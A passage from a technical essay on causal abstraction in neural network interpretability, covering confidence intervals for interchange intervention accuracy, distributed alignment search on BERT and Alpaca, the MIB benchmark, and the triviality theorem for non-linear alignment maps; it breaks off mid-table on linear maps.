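If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

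√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true value. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. To get the margin down to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This guarantee fails if the researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good, since each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. A simple way to build them is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving less to later ones. This makes the intervals wider. At 5,000 swaps, the margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a fixed sample size.

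A second method, which gives narrower intervals, uses an imaginary gambler. For each possible true score m, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m as the results come in. If m is the true score, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. We can therefore reject every m against which the money has grown that much, and the remaining values form the interval. When the results vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds, bets against wrong values make money quickly, so the interval shrinks fast.

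Asiaee tested both methods on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. The high-level models here were smaller versions of the same network, which kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer, so the experiment tests the statistics and not whether the network has a human concept. Each test swapped every retained unit with some probability p. The best method for 256 units kept those whose activations varied most:

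| Method, 256 units kept | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

At p = 0.1, the betting method needed 64 swaps to certify that the best model's true score was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. At p = 0.5, no reduced network came close to 90%.

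I find the difference between the columns more important than the savings in computation.

The same reduced network scores 99% or 69% depending on how many units each test swaps, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states how they chose the interventions. The score also depends on how the outputs are compared. In another test at p = 0.5, counting matching answers gave 67.4%, while comparing the full output probabilities gave 57.8%. At p = 0.2 or below, Asiaee found no detectable difference between the measures.

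Asiaee also applied the intervals to a different kind of claim about GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" as the next word. The test corrupts the sentence, restores the original activations in a few attention heads (components that move information between words), and measures how much of the preference returns. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of it, and restoring only 3 recovered 96.4%. After 2,000 prompts, the betting method's margin was about half a percentage point, compared with 7 points for the simpler method. Even the narrower intervals for 3 and 13 heads overlap.

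Searching for a site adds another source of error, because the best of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. Asiaee's simplest suggested correction divides the allowed chance of error by the number of candidate sites. With 100 candidates and 1,000 swaps at each, this widens the fixed-sample margin from 4.3 to 6.4 points.

None of this shows that IIA is the right thing to measure. Asiaee says that the method certifies an estimate for a given metric and distribution, but can't establish whether the proposed algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

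### Testing the score on systems with known answers

One way to evaluate a metric is to try it on systems whose correct description we already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) assembles ten such systems and compares more than thirty metrics on them. One system is a simulated gas of 128 particles, which the ideal gas law describes at low density. Another is the MOS 6502 processor, simulated transistor by transistor and described by the instructions it executes. A third is a transformer (the type of network used in modern language models) that a compiler built from a known program.

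The researchers also made wrong descriptions of each system, for example by raising the gas's density until the law failed, or by fixing one bit of the processor's main register at zero. A good metric should give almost no error for the right description and a clear error for the wrong one. Causal metrics were the most reliable at telling the two apart, ahead of metrics based on matching outputs or on probing.

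The researchers then built six small cases to expose particular weaknesses, and reported that IIA detected the fault in only two. It is worth comparing these results with what the procedure described above should be able to detect:

| Fault in the description | Should swaps between inputs reveal it? | Did IIA detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the output | no | no |
| It omits a backup path to the output | no | no |
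| It gives the wrong formula for an intermediate variable, and a later formula compensates | no | no |
| It says that an intermediate variable affects the output, but it doesn't | yes | yes |
| It is wrong only about a value that no input produces | no | yes |
| It says that an intermediate variable doesn't affect the output, but it does | yes | no |

The results in the last two rows aren't what this procedure should produce. A swap can't insert a value that no input produces, so it shouldn't detect the fifth fault. It should detect the sixth, because swapping an intermediate variable that affects the output should change the system's output when the description predicts no change. Méloux and colleagues probably implemented IIA differently from the way described here, so these two results are weak evidence about the usual version.

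Whether the third fault counts as a fault depends partly on what the description claims. The system computes m = 2x and then outputs m + 3, while the description says that m = 3x and that the output is ⅔m + 3. If the source has x = 4, both give 11 after the swap, whatever the base is. Setting m directly to 6 does distinguish them, because the system then outputs 9 while the description predicts 7. But in a neural network, researchers usually stipulate the label for a stored value and don't claim that the activations contain the number 2x rather than 3x. In that case, both descriptions are acceptable.

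The first two faults are more serious for IIA. In the second, an input determines an intermediate variable m, which alone determines the output, according to the description. But the system also has two variables, a and b, that the description omits, and it outputs "yes" if m is "yes" or if a and b differ. Every swap of m works as predicted as long as a and b stay equal, so finding the backup path requires changing variables that are irrelevant under the description.

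Méloux and colleagues propose a metric that does this, called the causal abstraction error. It averages the disagreement between system and description over many interventions, some of which also scramble the variables omitted from the description. It detected all six faults, and for most systems about 30 interventions were enough to tell a right description from a wrong one. But most of the ten larger systems had no omitted variables to scramble, so the evidence for the scrambling part of the test comes mainly from the small cases.

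Applying the metric to trained networks would be harder. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the whole second layer is in the leftover cell, and scrambling it would change the answer even though the description is correct. Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem in their circuits by declaring some wires internal and exempting them. In a trained network, researchers would have to decide which activations to exempt. The metric also needs a rule for turning each value of a high-level variable into suitable activations, and researchers rarely have one.

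Rare faults are hard to detect with any metric that samples at random. Méloux and colleagues tested this with compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their wrong description failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting the fault 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions, and this held for longer lists and larger transformers. The number of interventions needed therefore depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the network. By the same reasoning, if a description fails on one swap in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 30,000 random swaps.

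Asiaee's method can search for failures deliberately by sampling more interventions of the kinds that have failed before, then giving them less weight so that the estimate still refers to the original distribution. A test with five runs per method measured how many swaps were needed to show that a poor description scored below 70%. The median was 88 with random sampling and 118 with sampling guided by past failures. However, nearly half of all swaps failed in that test, so random sampling found failures easily. A fairer trial would use a description that rarely fails, because a directed search could save the most swaps there.

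## Distributed alignment search

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to choose a site in the network. If they choose the wrong one, they may conclude that the network lacks a variable that it stores elsewhere. Testing every group of neurons isn't practical, because a layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 subsets, and for a layer of 4,096 the number of subsets has more than 1,200 digits. The right site also may not be a group of neurons.

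There is little reason to expect a network to store each concept in a single neuron. The next layer computes weighted sums of all the activations, so it can read a direction that runs across a hundred neurons as easily as a single neuron. If we rotated a hidden state and adjusted the next layer's weights to match, the neurons' values would change, but the weighted sums and the network's outputs would stay the same. Neurons do have a somewhat special status in layers that use ReLU, because it acts on each neuron separately. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea of concepts spread across neurons to work from 1986 by Smolensky and others.

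Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. It searches among directions in a network's activations instead of individual neurons. It finds these directions by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to reduce an error.

### Swapping part of a rotated hidden state

Write the hidden state h as a column of d numbers. DAS multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix R, whose rows are d perpendicular directions of length one. The result, R·h, lists how much of each direction h contains. Multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The researcher reserves k of the new coordinates for the high-level variable. If P is the matrix that keeps those k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I is the matrix that changes nothing, the swap is

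h' = Rᵀ[(I − P)·R·h_base + P·R·h_source]

As in the 20-degree example, we rotate both hidden states, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, and rotate back to get h'. The network then finishes the base run from h'. To swap two variables at once, DAS assigns each variable its own block of coordinates and its own source.

Since RᵀR = I, the same formula can also take this form:

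h' = h_base + RᵀPR·(h_source − h_base)

The swap adds to the base whatever part of the difference between the two hidden states lies in the chosen subspace. When k is 1, the subspace is a single direction r, and the formula becomes

h' = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base)·r

For example, let the base be (3, 1), the source (1, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The component along r is 2.6 in the base and 4.6 in the source, so we add 2r to the base and get (4.2, 2.6). The component along r is now 4.6, a value that a real input produces. But the first neuron is at 4.2, higher than in either run, and perhaps no input produces this whole hidden state.

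The second formula also shows that the swap depends only on the subspace, since rotating the k reserved coordinates among themselves leaves h' unchanged. So when k is greater than 1, DAS identifies the subspace as a whole, and the individual directions inside it need not mean anything.

### Training the rotation

Each training example consists of a base, a source, the variable to swap, and the answer that the high-level model gives after the swap. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the base could be A, A, B, B and the source C, D, E, E. The value of same(1,2) is "no" for the source. Putting that value into the base run changes the high-level model's answer from "yes" to "no".

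DAS makes the corresponding swap in the network with its current R and records the probability that the network then gives to "no". If the probability is 0.2, the loss for this example is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If a better rotation raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The total over all pairs is

Loss(R) = − Σ ln p_R( H(b; V ← s) )

where H(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's answer after the swap, as before, and p_R is the probability that the network gives to that answer after the swap with R. IIA itself would not work as a loss. It only counts right and wrong answers, so a small change in R usually leaves it exactly where it was.

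The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, and only the rotation changes. The researcher still makes most of the decisions:

| | DAS | Boundless DAS (2023 extension) |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | chosen by hand | chosen by hand |
| Layer, and token position in a language model | chosen by hand | chosen by hand |
| Number of coordinates, k | chosen by hand | learned |
| Directions of the coordinates | learned | learned |

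In practice, researchers run the search at several layers, positions and values of k, and report the best result. DAS is also supervised, and its training targets come from the hypothesis being tested. It maximizes nearly the same quantity that researchers later report as evidence, so the result needs controls that a swap at a fixed site doesn't.

### Results on the two original tasks

For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with two ways of using whole neurons. One tried groups of neighbouring neurons by brute force. The other took the learned rotation and replaced it with the closest match to individual neurons. These are the best scores in the network's first layer:

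| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| same(1,2) and same(3,4) | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| same(1,2) only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The best DAS score for the two-variable algorithm was 67% in the second layer and about 50%, or chance, in the third. We would expect these scores if the network compares the objects in its first layer and then combines the results.

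The table is good evidence that this network stores sameness along directions, but the brute-force figures probably understate how well sets of neurons can represent it. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a variable to occupy neighbouring ones. The scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation. Overfitting is not a great worry in such a small network, though, and the 52% in the last row shows that DAS couldn't make just any algorithm fit.

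Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the subspace for same(1,2) contained the identity of the first object. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained another one within the subspace, which scored 50% or 51%. The same search in BERT scored 97% or 98%, which is the evidence that BERT's "entailment" variable is really a pair of stored words.

BERT's results were also less clear because a rival algorithm scored almost as well as the favoured one. In the ninth layer, DAS found a perfect match to an algorithm with one variable for entailment between the two words and another for negation, using 256 of the 768 coordinates for each. But an algorithm that stores only the identity of a single word scored up to 96% in that layer. That is a gap of 4 points, compared with 48 between the favoured algorithm and a rival in the small network. The published brute-force scores for BERT can't be used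 to clarify this, because all nine are identical to those for the small network, which looks like a copying mistake.

### A price question for Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an existing language model with 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price from 0.00 to 9.99. They kept the limits between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. Within that range, Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

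Alpaca's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so trying every k would have taken too long. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. If b₁ and b₂ are the two boundaries, coordinate number i gets the weight

mᵢ = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) · sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so mᵢ is near 1 well inside the block and near 0 well outside it. During training, the swap mixes the two runs, giving coordinate i the value (1 − mᵢ) times the base's value plus mᵢ times the source's. β sets how gradually the weights change at the block's edges. With boundaries at 0 and 300 and β at 10, coordinate 290 has a weight of 0.73, and gradient descent can still shift the boundary. With β at 1, the weight is above 0.9999. Training gradually lowers β, and for the final test every weight becomes exactly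 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms, each of which would answer every prompt correctly:

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | Typical IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| Both limits, as a single value | 72% | 60% |

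Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any single score, because DAS had the same freedom for all four algorithms and did much better with the two that check the limits separately. IIA can exceed Alpaca's 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes pushes the model into a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. Alpaca seemed to complete the checks around the tenth of its 32 layers, a token or two after the price, and later copy the results to the last token of the prompt. When the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the coordinates.

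Wu and colleagues also tested whether the learned alignment still worked when they changed the prompts. In the most informative test, they trained an alignment for "the price is above the lower limit" with the limits fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it without further training on limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The best IIA was 94% before the change and 95% after it. If the subspace had stored "the price is above 5.49", it would have given the wrong value for nearly every price inside the new limits. So within this task, the variable seems to represent whether the price is above the lower limit stated in the prompt, as the algorithm requires.

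The alignment for both limits also held with 20 irrelevant opening passages, though its best IIA fell from 86% to 83%. Its best IIA was also 83% when the answers had to be "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". In that test, the scores fell mainly in the last layers at the final token, where Alpaca would be preparing its output word. All of these prompts still asked about prices in dollars.

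Another check used 1,000 prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. The best IIA was 71%, which Wu and colleagues point out is far above the model's accuracy of zero on those prompts. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right output. I don't think zero is the right comparison, because the question has two possible answers and a swap that merely randomised the output would be right about half the time. The stronger evidence for their reading is that high scores appeared at largely the same layers and positions as before.

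### Controls for a supervised search

A search over subspaces can fit its training data in many ways. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space means setting k(d − k) independent numbers, which is 48 for a 4-dimensional subspace of 16 neurons and more than a million for a 300-dimensional subspace of Alpaca's hidden state.

Researchers can test the rotation on pairs that weren't used in training, but it is safer to split the inputs into training and test groups first and then form pairs within each group. A thousand inputs give a million ordered pairs, so if a researcher holds out a random tenth of the pairs, almost every input in the test set will also have appeared in training, and the rotation may be fitted to quirks of those inputs. Testing on new values, such as new price limits, is stricter still.

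A large network may contain accidental structure that a search can exploit, and testing on held-out pairs doesn't rule this out. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but their result suggests that this holds only when the layer isn't very large compared with the input.

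Wu and colleagues repeated the check with an untrained 7-billion-parameter network of the same design as Alpaca. This network almost never answered the price question, since its output could be any word. Yet the trained alignments at different tokens scored between 0% and 69%. The better ones roughly amounted to always giving the most frequent answer, which would score 66%. They had found a direction that made the network output "yes" or "no" but did not distinguish the cases where each was right. Wu and colleagues could equally well find a direction that made it output "dog" or "give".

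These alignments fell to 0% on every changed-prompt test, and also when Wu and colleagues moved them to another untrained network with different random weights. The changed prompts therefore showed that the respectable result on the original prompts was spurious. A random rotation is a much easier baseline to beat. In the trained Alpaca, at the tenth layer just after the price, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA for the two-limit algorithm from 83% to 53%. This shows that the choice of subspace matters, but not how much a search could achieve by fitting noise, because a random rotation is not trained.

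A control task measures the flexibility of the search more directly. We keep the trained network but replace the high-level variable with an arbitrary one. For hierarchical equality with 20 shapes, we could flip a coin to label each shape red or blue, and replace same(1,2) with "shapes 1 and 2 have the same label". The network was never trained on these labels, so we wouldn't expect it to compute this variable. We then run DAS with the same k, the same number of pairs and the same amount of training. If the arbitrary variable scores 90% on held-out pairs, a score of 95% for sameness is weak evidence that the network computes sameness. If the arbitrary variable scores about the same as a swap that does nothing, the search isn't flexible enough to explain the result for sameness.

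The control task has to reuse familiar shapes in new combinations, because nothing could predict the coin flip for a new shape. A variable for sameness should also work for shapes that were not used in the search. Both tests are therefore worth running, one on new combinations, where the control task gives a fair comparison, and one on new shapes.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

For several years researchers tested each new method on their own tasks, which made the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark with fixed pairs of inputs and separate data for training, tuning and testing. One test set is private, so teams must submit their alignments to be scored on it. The language models range from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) through Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

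In its multiple-choice task, well-chosen pairs of inputs can separate two variables that normally go together. The hypothesis is that a model first finds the right answer's position in the list and then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the base has options A to D and the right answer is D, while the source has options Q to T and the right answer is R, in second place. The model should answer B, the second letter in the base, if a swap transfers the position, and R if it transfers the letter itself.

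These are the scores for the position variable in Gemma-2:

| What the swap can use | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 77% | 93% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 84% |
| Selected principal components | 52% | 81% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51% | 65% |
| Whole hidden state | 44% | 77% |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state using only a few features from a very large set, and many researchers had hoped that these features would correspond to concepts. Both methods construct their features without the high-level model, which only helps to select among them afterwards.

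DAS had the best scores on most tasks, and sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues say that the success of DAS is unsurprising, since it is the only method that uses the high-level model to build its features. They treat its performance as a target for unsupervised methods. I would add that the table ranks methods by how well they make a swap succeed, which isn't quite the same as how well they find what the network uses.

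The multiple-choice scores are also imprecise. The task has 110 training examples and 50 in each test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for 50 swaps is 19 percentage points.

Some familiar concepts proved hard to isolate. In one task, the prompts ask for a city's country, continent or language. Half of the test prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change, and the other half ask about an attribute that it should not change. DAS reached 85% for continent in Gemma-2's best layer and 83% in Llama's, but only 67% and 64% for country. No method found more than faint evidence of a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. All of these scores cover only inputs that the model answered correctly.

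Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported on an open competition that used the benchmark. One team entered the part about high-level variables. Its non-linear extensions of DAS raised the average score in Llama for the variable representing a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn, however, that a flexible enough map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

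Other work has studied more complicated concepts, such as another person's beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) attributes the ability to track beliefs to a mechanism it calls a lookback. Testing for a belief variable with swaps requires stories in which somebody is mistaken. If Ann sees her keys go into a drawer and they stay there, "where Ann thinks the keys are" and "where the keys are" have the same value, so swapping either one should give the same answer. The predicted answers differ only if someone moves the keys while Ann is out of the room.

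### Searching without a proposed algorithm

DAS can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the activations alone. Their method assumes that neurons affect later neurons only through a small number of hidden factors, each determined by several neurons and influencing several later ones.

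Without further assumptions, many sets of factors would explain the same activations, since we could split one factor into two without changing any neuron. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that every factor has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that influences only that factor and at least one influenced by only that factor. They prove that the pattern of connections then determines the factors, apart from their order. The values of each factor can still be relabelled, so the method could find a two-valued factor without determining which value means "yes". It also can't name the factor, so a person still has to decide whether it is sameness, evenness, or something we have no word for.

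On artificial systems with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, excluding the cases with the most complicated rules. The correlation would have been lower if the method had found the right subspace but mixed the factors together. When Saulus and colleagues mixed the factors on purpose in a subset of these tests, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.70.

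Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks, with 96 hidden neurons each, to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by six. A person would check that the number is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of three. They extracted three factors and compared them with these concepts and with irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by seven. Dependence between the factors and the concepts, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the irrelevant ones.

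The evidence that the networks use the human method is much better for checking evenness than for checking divisibility by three. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with evenness. A factor that stored only the final answer would have a correlation of about 0.45, because every multiple of six is even, so this factor must contain something more. The correlation with divisibility by three was only 0.32, and the final answer alone would give about 0.63, so there is little reason here to think that the networks check for three separately.

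Researchers also have to set the number of factors in advance, and Saulus and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes a network's answers as the learned model predicts. For now, researchers can use the method to propose high-level variables, but they would still have to test them with swaps.

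## How much freedom the alignment map may have

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a further limit on the map, any network that solves a task and meets a few mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task, which makes the definition trivial. They also trained flexible maps to test how much this matters in practice.

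### The triviality theorem

The theorem covers any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

1. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of all texts and all digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps complete information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
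4. The network is big enough to have a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, each layer has an invertible map that makes every interchange intervention give the answer the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then exactly 100% for the algorithm we believe in and for all its rivals. This result doesn't depend on relabelling "yes" as "no", because the maps change only the hidden layers.

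Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the condition that every layer keeps the whole input, if we treat activations as numbers with unlimited digits. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality doesn't meet this condition. It gives some different inputs identical hidden states, which no invertible map can separate, so we could rule out the algorithm that stores the first object's identity.

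A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a task has 16 inputs, and we want to match a layer of two neurons to an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is same(1,2). We can choose a map that turns the hidden state for input 5 into the pair (5, 5), the one for input 12 into (12, 12), and so on. We assign the first coordinate to same(1,2) and leave the second unassigned. The first coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up whether that input's first two objects match.

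If input 5 is the base and input 12 is the source, copying the first coordinate from the source gives (12, 5). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state the map translates it back into. The pair also identifies the source and the base, so we know what the algorithm predicts. If it predicts "yes", we choose an unused hidden state that makes the network answer "yes". There are infinitely many such states, because small enough changes to a hidden state leave the answer the same. Once we have done this for all 240 pairs of different inputs, every swap succeeds.

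The map in this example is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The two coordinates identify the source and the base, and the map uses them to look up the right answer and select a hidden state that produces it. The rest of the network only has to turn that hidden state into a "yes" or a "no", so successful swaps are not evidence that the network uses sameness.

### What flexible maps achieve in practice

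The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but gradient descent might never find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of maps. The simplest leaves the activations unchanged, and a search picks individual neurons for each variable. The linear maps multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear maps are reversible networks, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs.

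A reversible network splits the activations into two halves, a and b. It replaces a with a + F(b), where F is a small trained network, and then replaces b with b + G(a), using the new a. To undo this, we subtract G(a) from b and then F(b) from a. F and G can be as complicated as we like, and stacking several such layers makes the map more flexible.

On hierarchical equality, linear maps gave the same pattern as the original DAS experiment, with much lower scores for same(1,2) in the network's third layer. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, scores were close to 100% in all three layers. The linear result suggests where the network makes its comparisons, and we lose this information with the more flexible map. The third layer still contains enough traces of the objects for the map to compute whether the first two match, even if the network doesn't use them.

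Flexible maps also worked on networks that had learned nothing. With random weights, the best score on hierarchical equality was over 80%.

The results for language models are more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with published copies from many stages of training. The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which stores whether the giver is the person named first or second. Flipping this value should change the answer from "Ann" to "Ben".

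Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones (160 and 410 million parameters) learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four. With random weights, all four had perfect alignment scores. The two smaller models (31 and 70 million parameters) scored somewhat lower after training, perhaps because training had squeezed their hidden states into fewer directions, which would make the information harder for a map to extract. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

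These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If the base and the source are the same input, no map can change the network's output, because translating the activations and back leaves them unchanged. A network that gets this input wrong will therefore fail on that pair. But nearly all test pairs consist of two different inputs, and for those the map can make the network give the predicted answer. So a network can have an IIA near 100% even if its answers to ordinary inputs differ from the algorithm's. Researchers can catch this by also reporting the network's accuracy without swaps, as Sutter and colleagues do.

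### Where the flexible maps failed

The algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored about 50% on the trained network with every kind of map, including the ten-layer one. This seems to contradict the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million didn't get above 55% even on its training data. They conclude that the map was too small to fit the very complicated function the theorem requires.

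Distances between hidden states suggest why this algorithm was harder to fit than the others. In the third layer, the closest two hidden states in a large sample were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that differed in the value of same(1,2) or same(3,4) were about 0.015 apart. Training had moved the hidden states of inputs with the same comparison values close together without quite merging them, so a map could recover those values much more easily than the objects.

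In the main experiment, where random language models got perfect scores, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names could. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, they could no longer find a successful map for the random network. The trained network still had a perfect score with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a linear map. The paper's main discussion mentions the failure without saying that it occurred only in the random network. This omission makes the result look worse for causal abstraction than it is, because the test on new names did distinguish a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

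A failed search doesn't prove that no map exists. For the smallest random model, the loss hardly moved between training steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. Had the researchers stopped at step 5,000, they would have concluded that the map couldn't fit. In a separate test with five trained copies of the largest model, they found no good map for one copy, even though it solved the task. They suspect they hadn't tuned the search enough.

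### An older argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers debated a similar problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every program of a simple kind. Suppose a rock passes through four different physical states in four seconds, and a program alternates between states A and B. We can define A as "the rock is in its first or third state" and B as "the rock is in its second or fourth state". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. In 1992 John Searle similarly argued that a wall implements a word processor.

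David Chalmers answered that the match must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. A program has rules for states it never entered, but the rock's history over four seconds doesn't show whether the rock would follow them. Chalmers also required each part of the program's state to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Putnam's definitions use the state of the whole rock at each moment, so no separate part of the rock corresponds to anything in the program.

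Causal abstraction turns these requirements into tests, because interventions show what would have happened and each high-level variable has its own coordinates. But the lookup table passes these tests too, because it gives same(1,2) its own coordinate and every swap has the predicted effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. It is narrower in one respect, since it applies only to networks that solve the task.

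Requiring the parts to be physically separate, such as different groups of neurons, would let Chalmers's answer exclude the lookup table. But it would also exclude the rotations that DAS finds, in which the same neurons can contribute to several variables. This requirement is too strict if we think the trained network for hierarchical equality really compares the objects in each pair.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

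Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept the theorem's conclusion. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm if any invertible map, however strange, makes the two match. They reason from the interventionist view of causation, on which a causal explanation shows how to change an outcome and what would happen if things were different. Such a map provides both. It shows which activations to set to make the network behave as though the first two objects differ, and it lets us change one variable without disturbing the others.

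They compare the theorem to older results that people usually regard as good news. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of that system. Such results let us infer from an agent's successful behavior that it has some internal structure, but not what that structure looks like. The theorem can likewise be good news for someone who only wants to control a network, since its proof shows how to construct the map.

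But Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour. Their example is the circuit in which D₁ compares objects 1 and 2, but only D₂, which computes the final answer directly, affects the output. This circuit counts as implementing the usual algorithm if we define same(3,4) as "D₁ and D₂ agree".

Suppose D₁ and D₂ are both "yes" on the base, so that under this translation same(1,2) and same(3,4) are also "yes". On the source, same(1,2) is "no". We swap that value into the base and leave same(3,4) at "yes". To translate back, we set D₁ to "no", and D₂ must then also be "no", since the two have to agree. The output changes to "no", which matches the algorithm's output. But D₁ has no effect on the output in the original circuit, so the output changed because translating back changed D₂.

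Every swap succeeds in this way, so the algorithm has an IIA of 100%. But it would still mislead us about the circuit. Suppose further training damages D₁, so that it sometimes labels two different objects as the same. If the circuit worked like the algorithm, its final answers would become less accurate, but they stay correct because D₂ never used D₁.

This illustrates one reason Geiger, Harding and Icard give for wanting more than implementation. We usually want to know what a system will do after further training, on untried inputs, or on a task we can't define exactly. An algorithm is more likely to help us predict this if the map relies on quantities that the system itself uses.

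The choice between saying that the circuit "implements the algorithm but isn't explained by it" and saying that it "doesn't really implement the algorithm" is partly a choice of words. But the weak sense of "implements" is less useful for identifying concepts. If every network that solves hierarchical equality (and meets the other conditions) implements every algorithm for it, then we learn nothing new about a particular network by finding that it implements the one with same(1,2). To attribute a concept of sameness to the network, we need the stronger claim that the algorithm explains it.

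Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that the maps in the theorem look artificial and were "strikingly difficult" to find, and say that even reversible networks with several layers couldn't learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the same kind of map did learn to match the two algorithms that use same(1,2) and the one for indirect object identification, including in networks that couldn't do the task. So we can't rely on training difficulty to rule out misleading maps.

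### The case for linear maps

One obvious response is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the translation of the circuit with D₁ and D₂. To see why, write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and consider two swaps that both change same(1,2) from "no" to "yes":

| Base (D₁, D₂) | Source (D₁, D₂) | Difference | Answer after the swap should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
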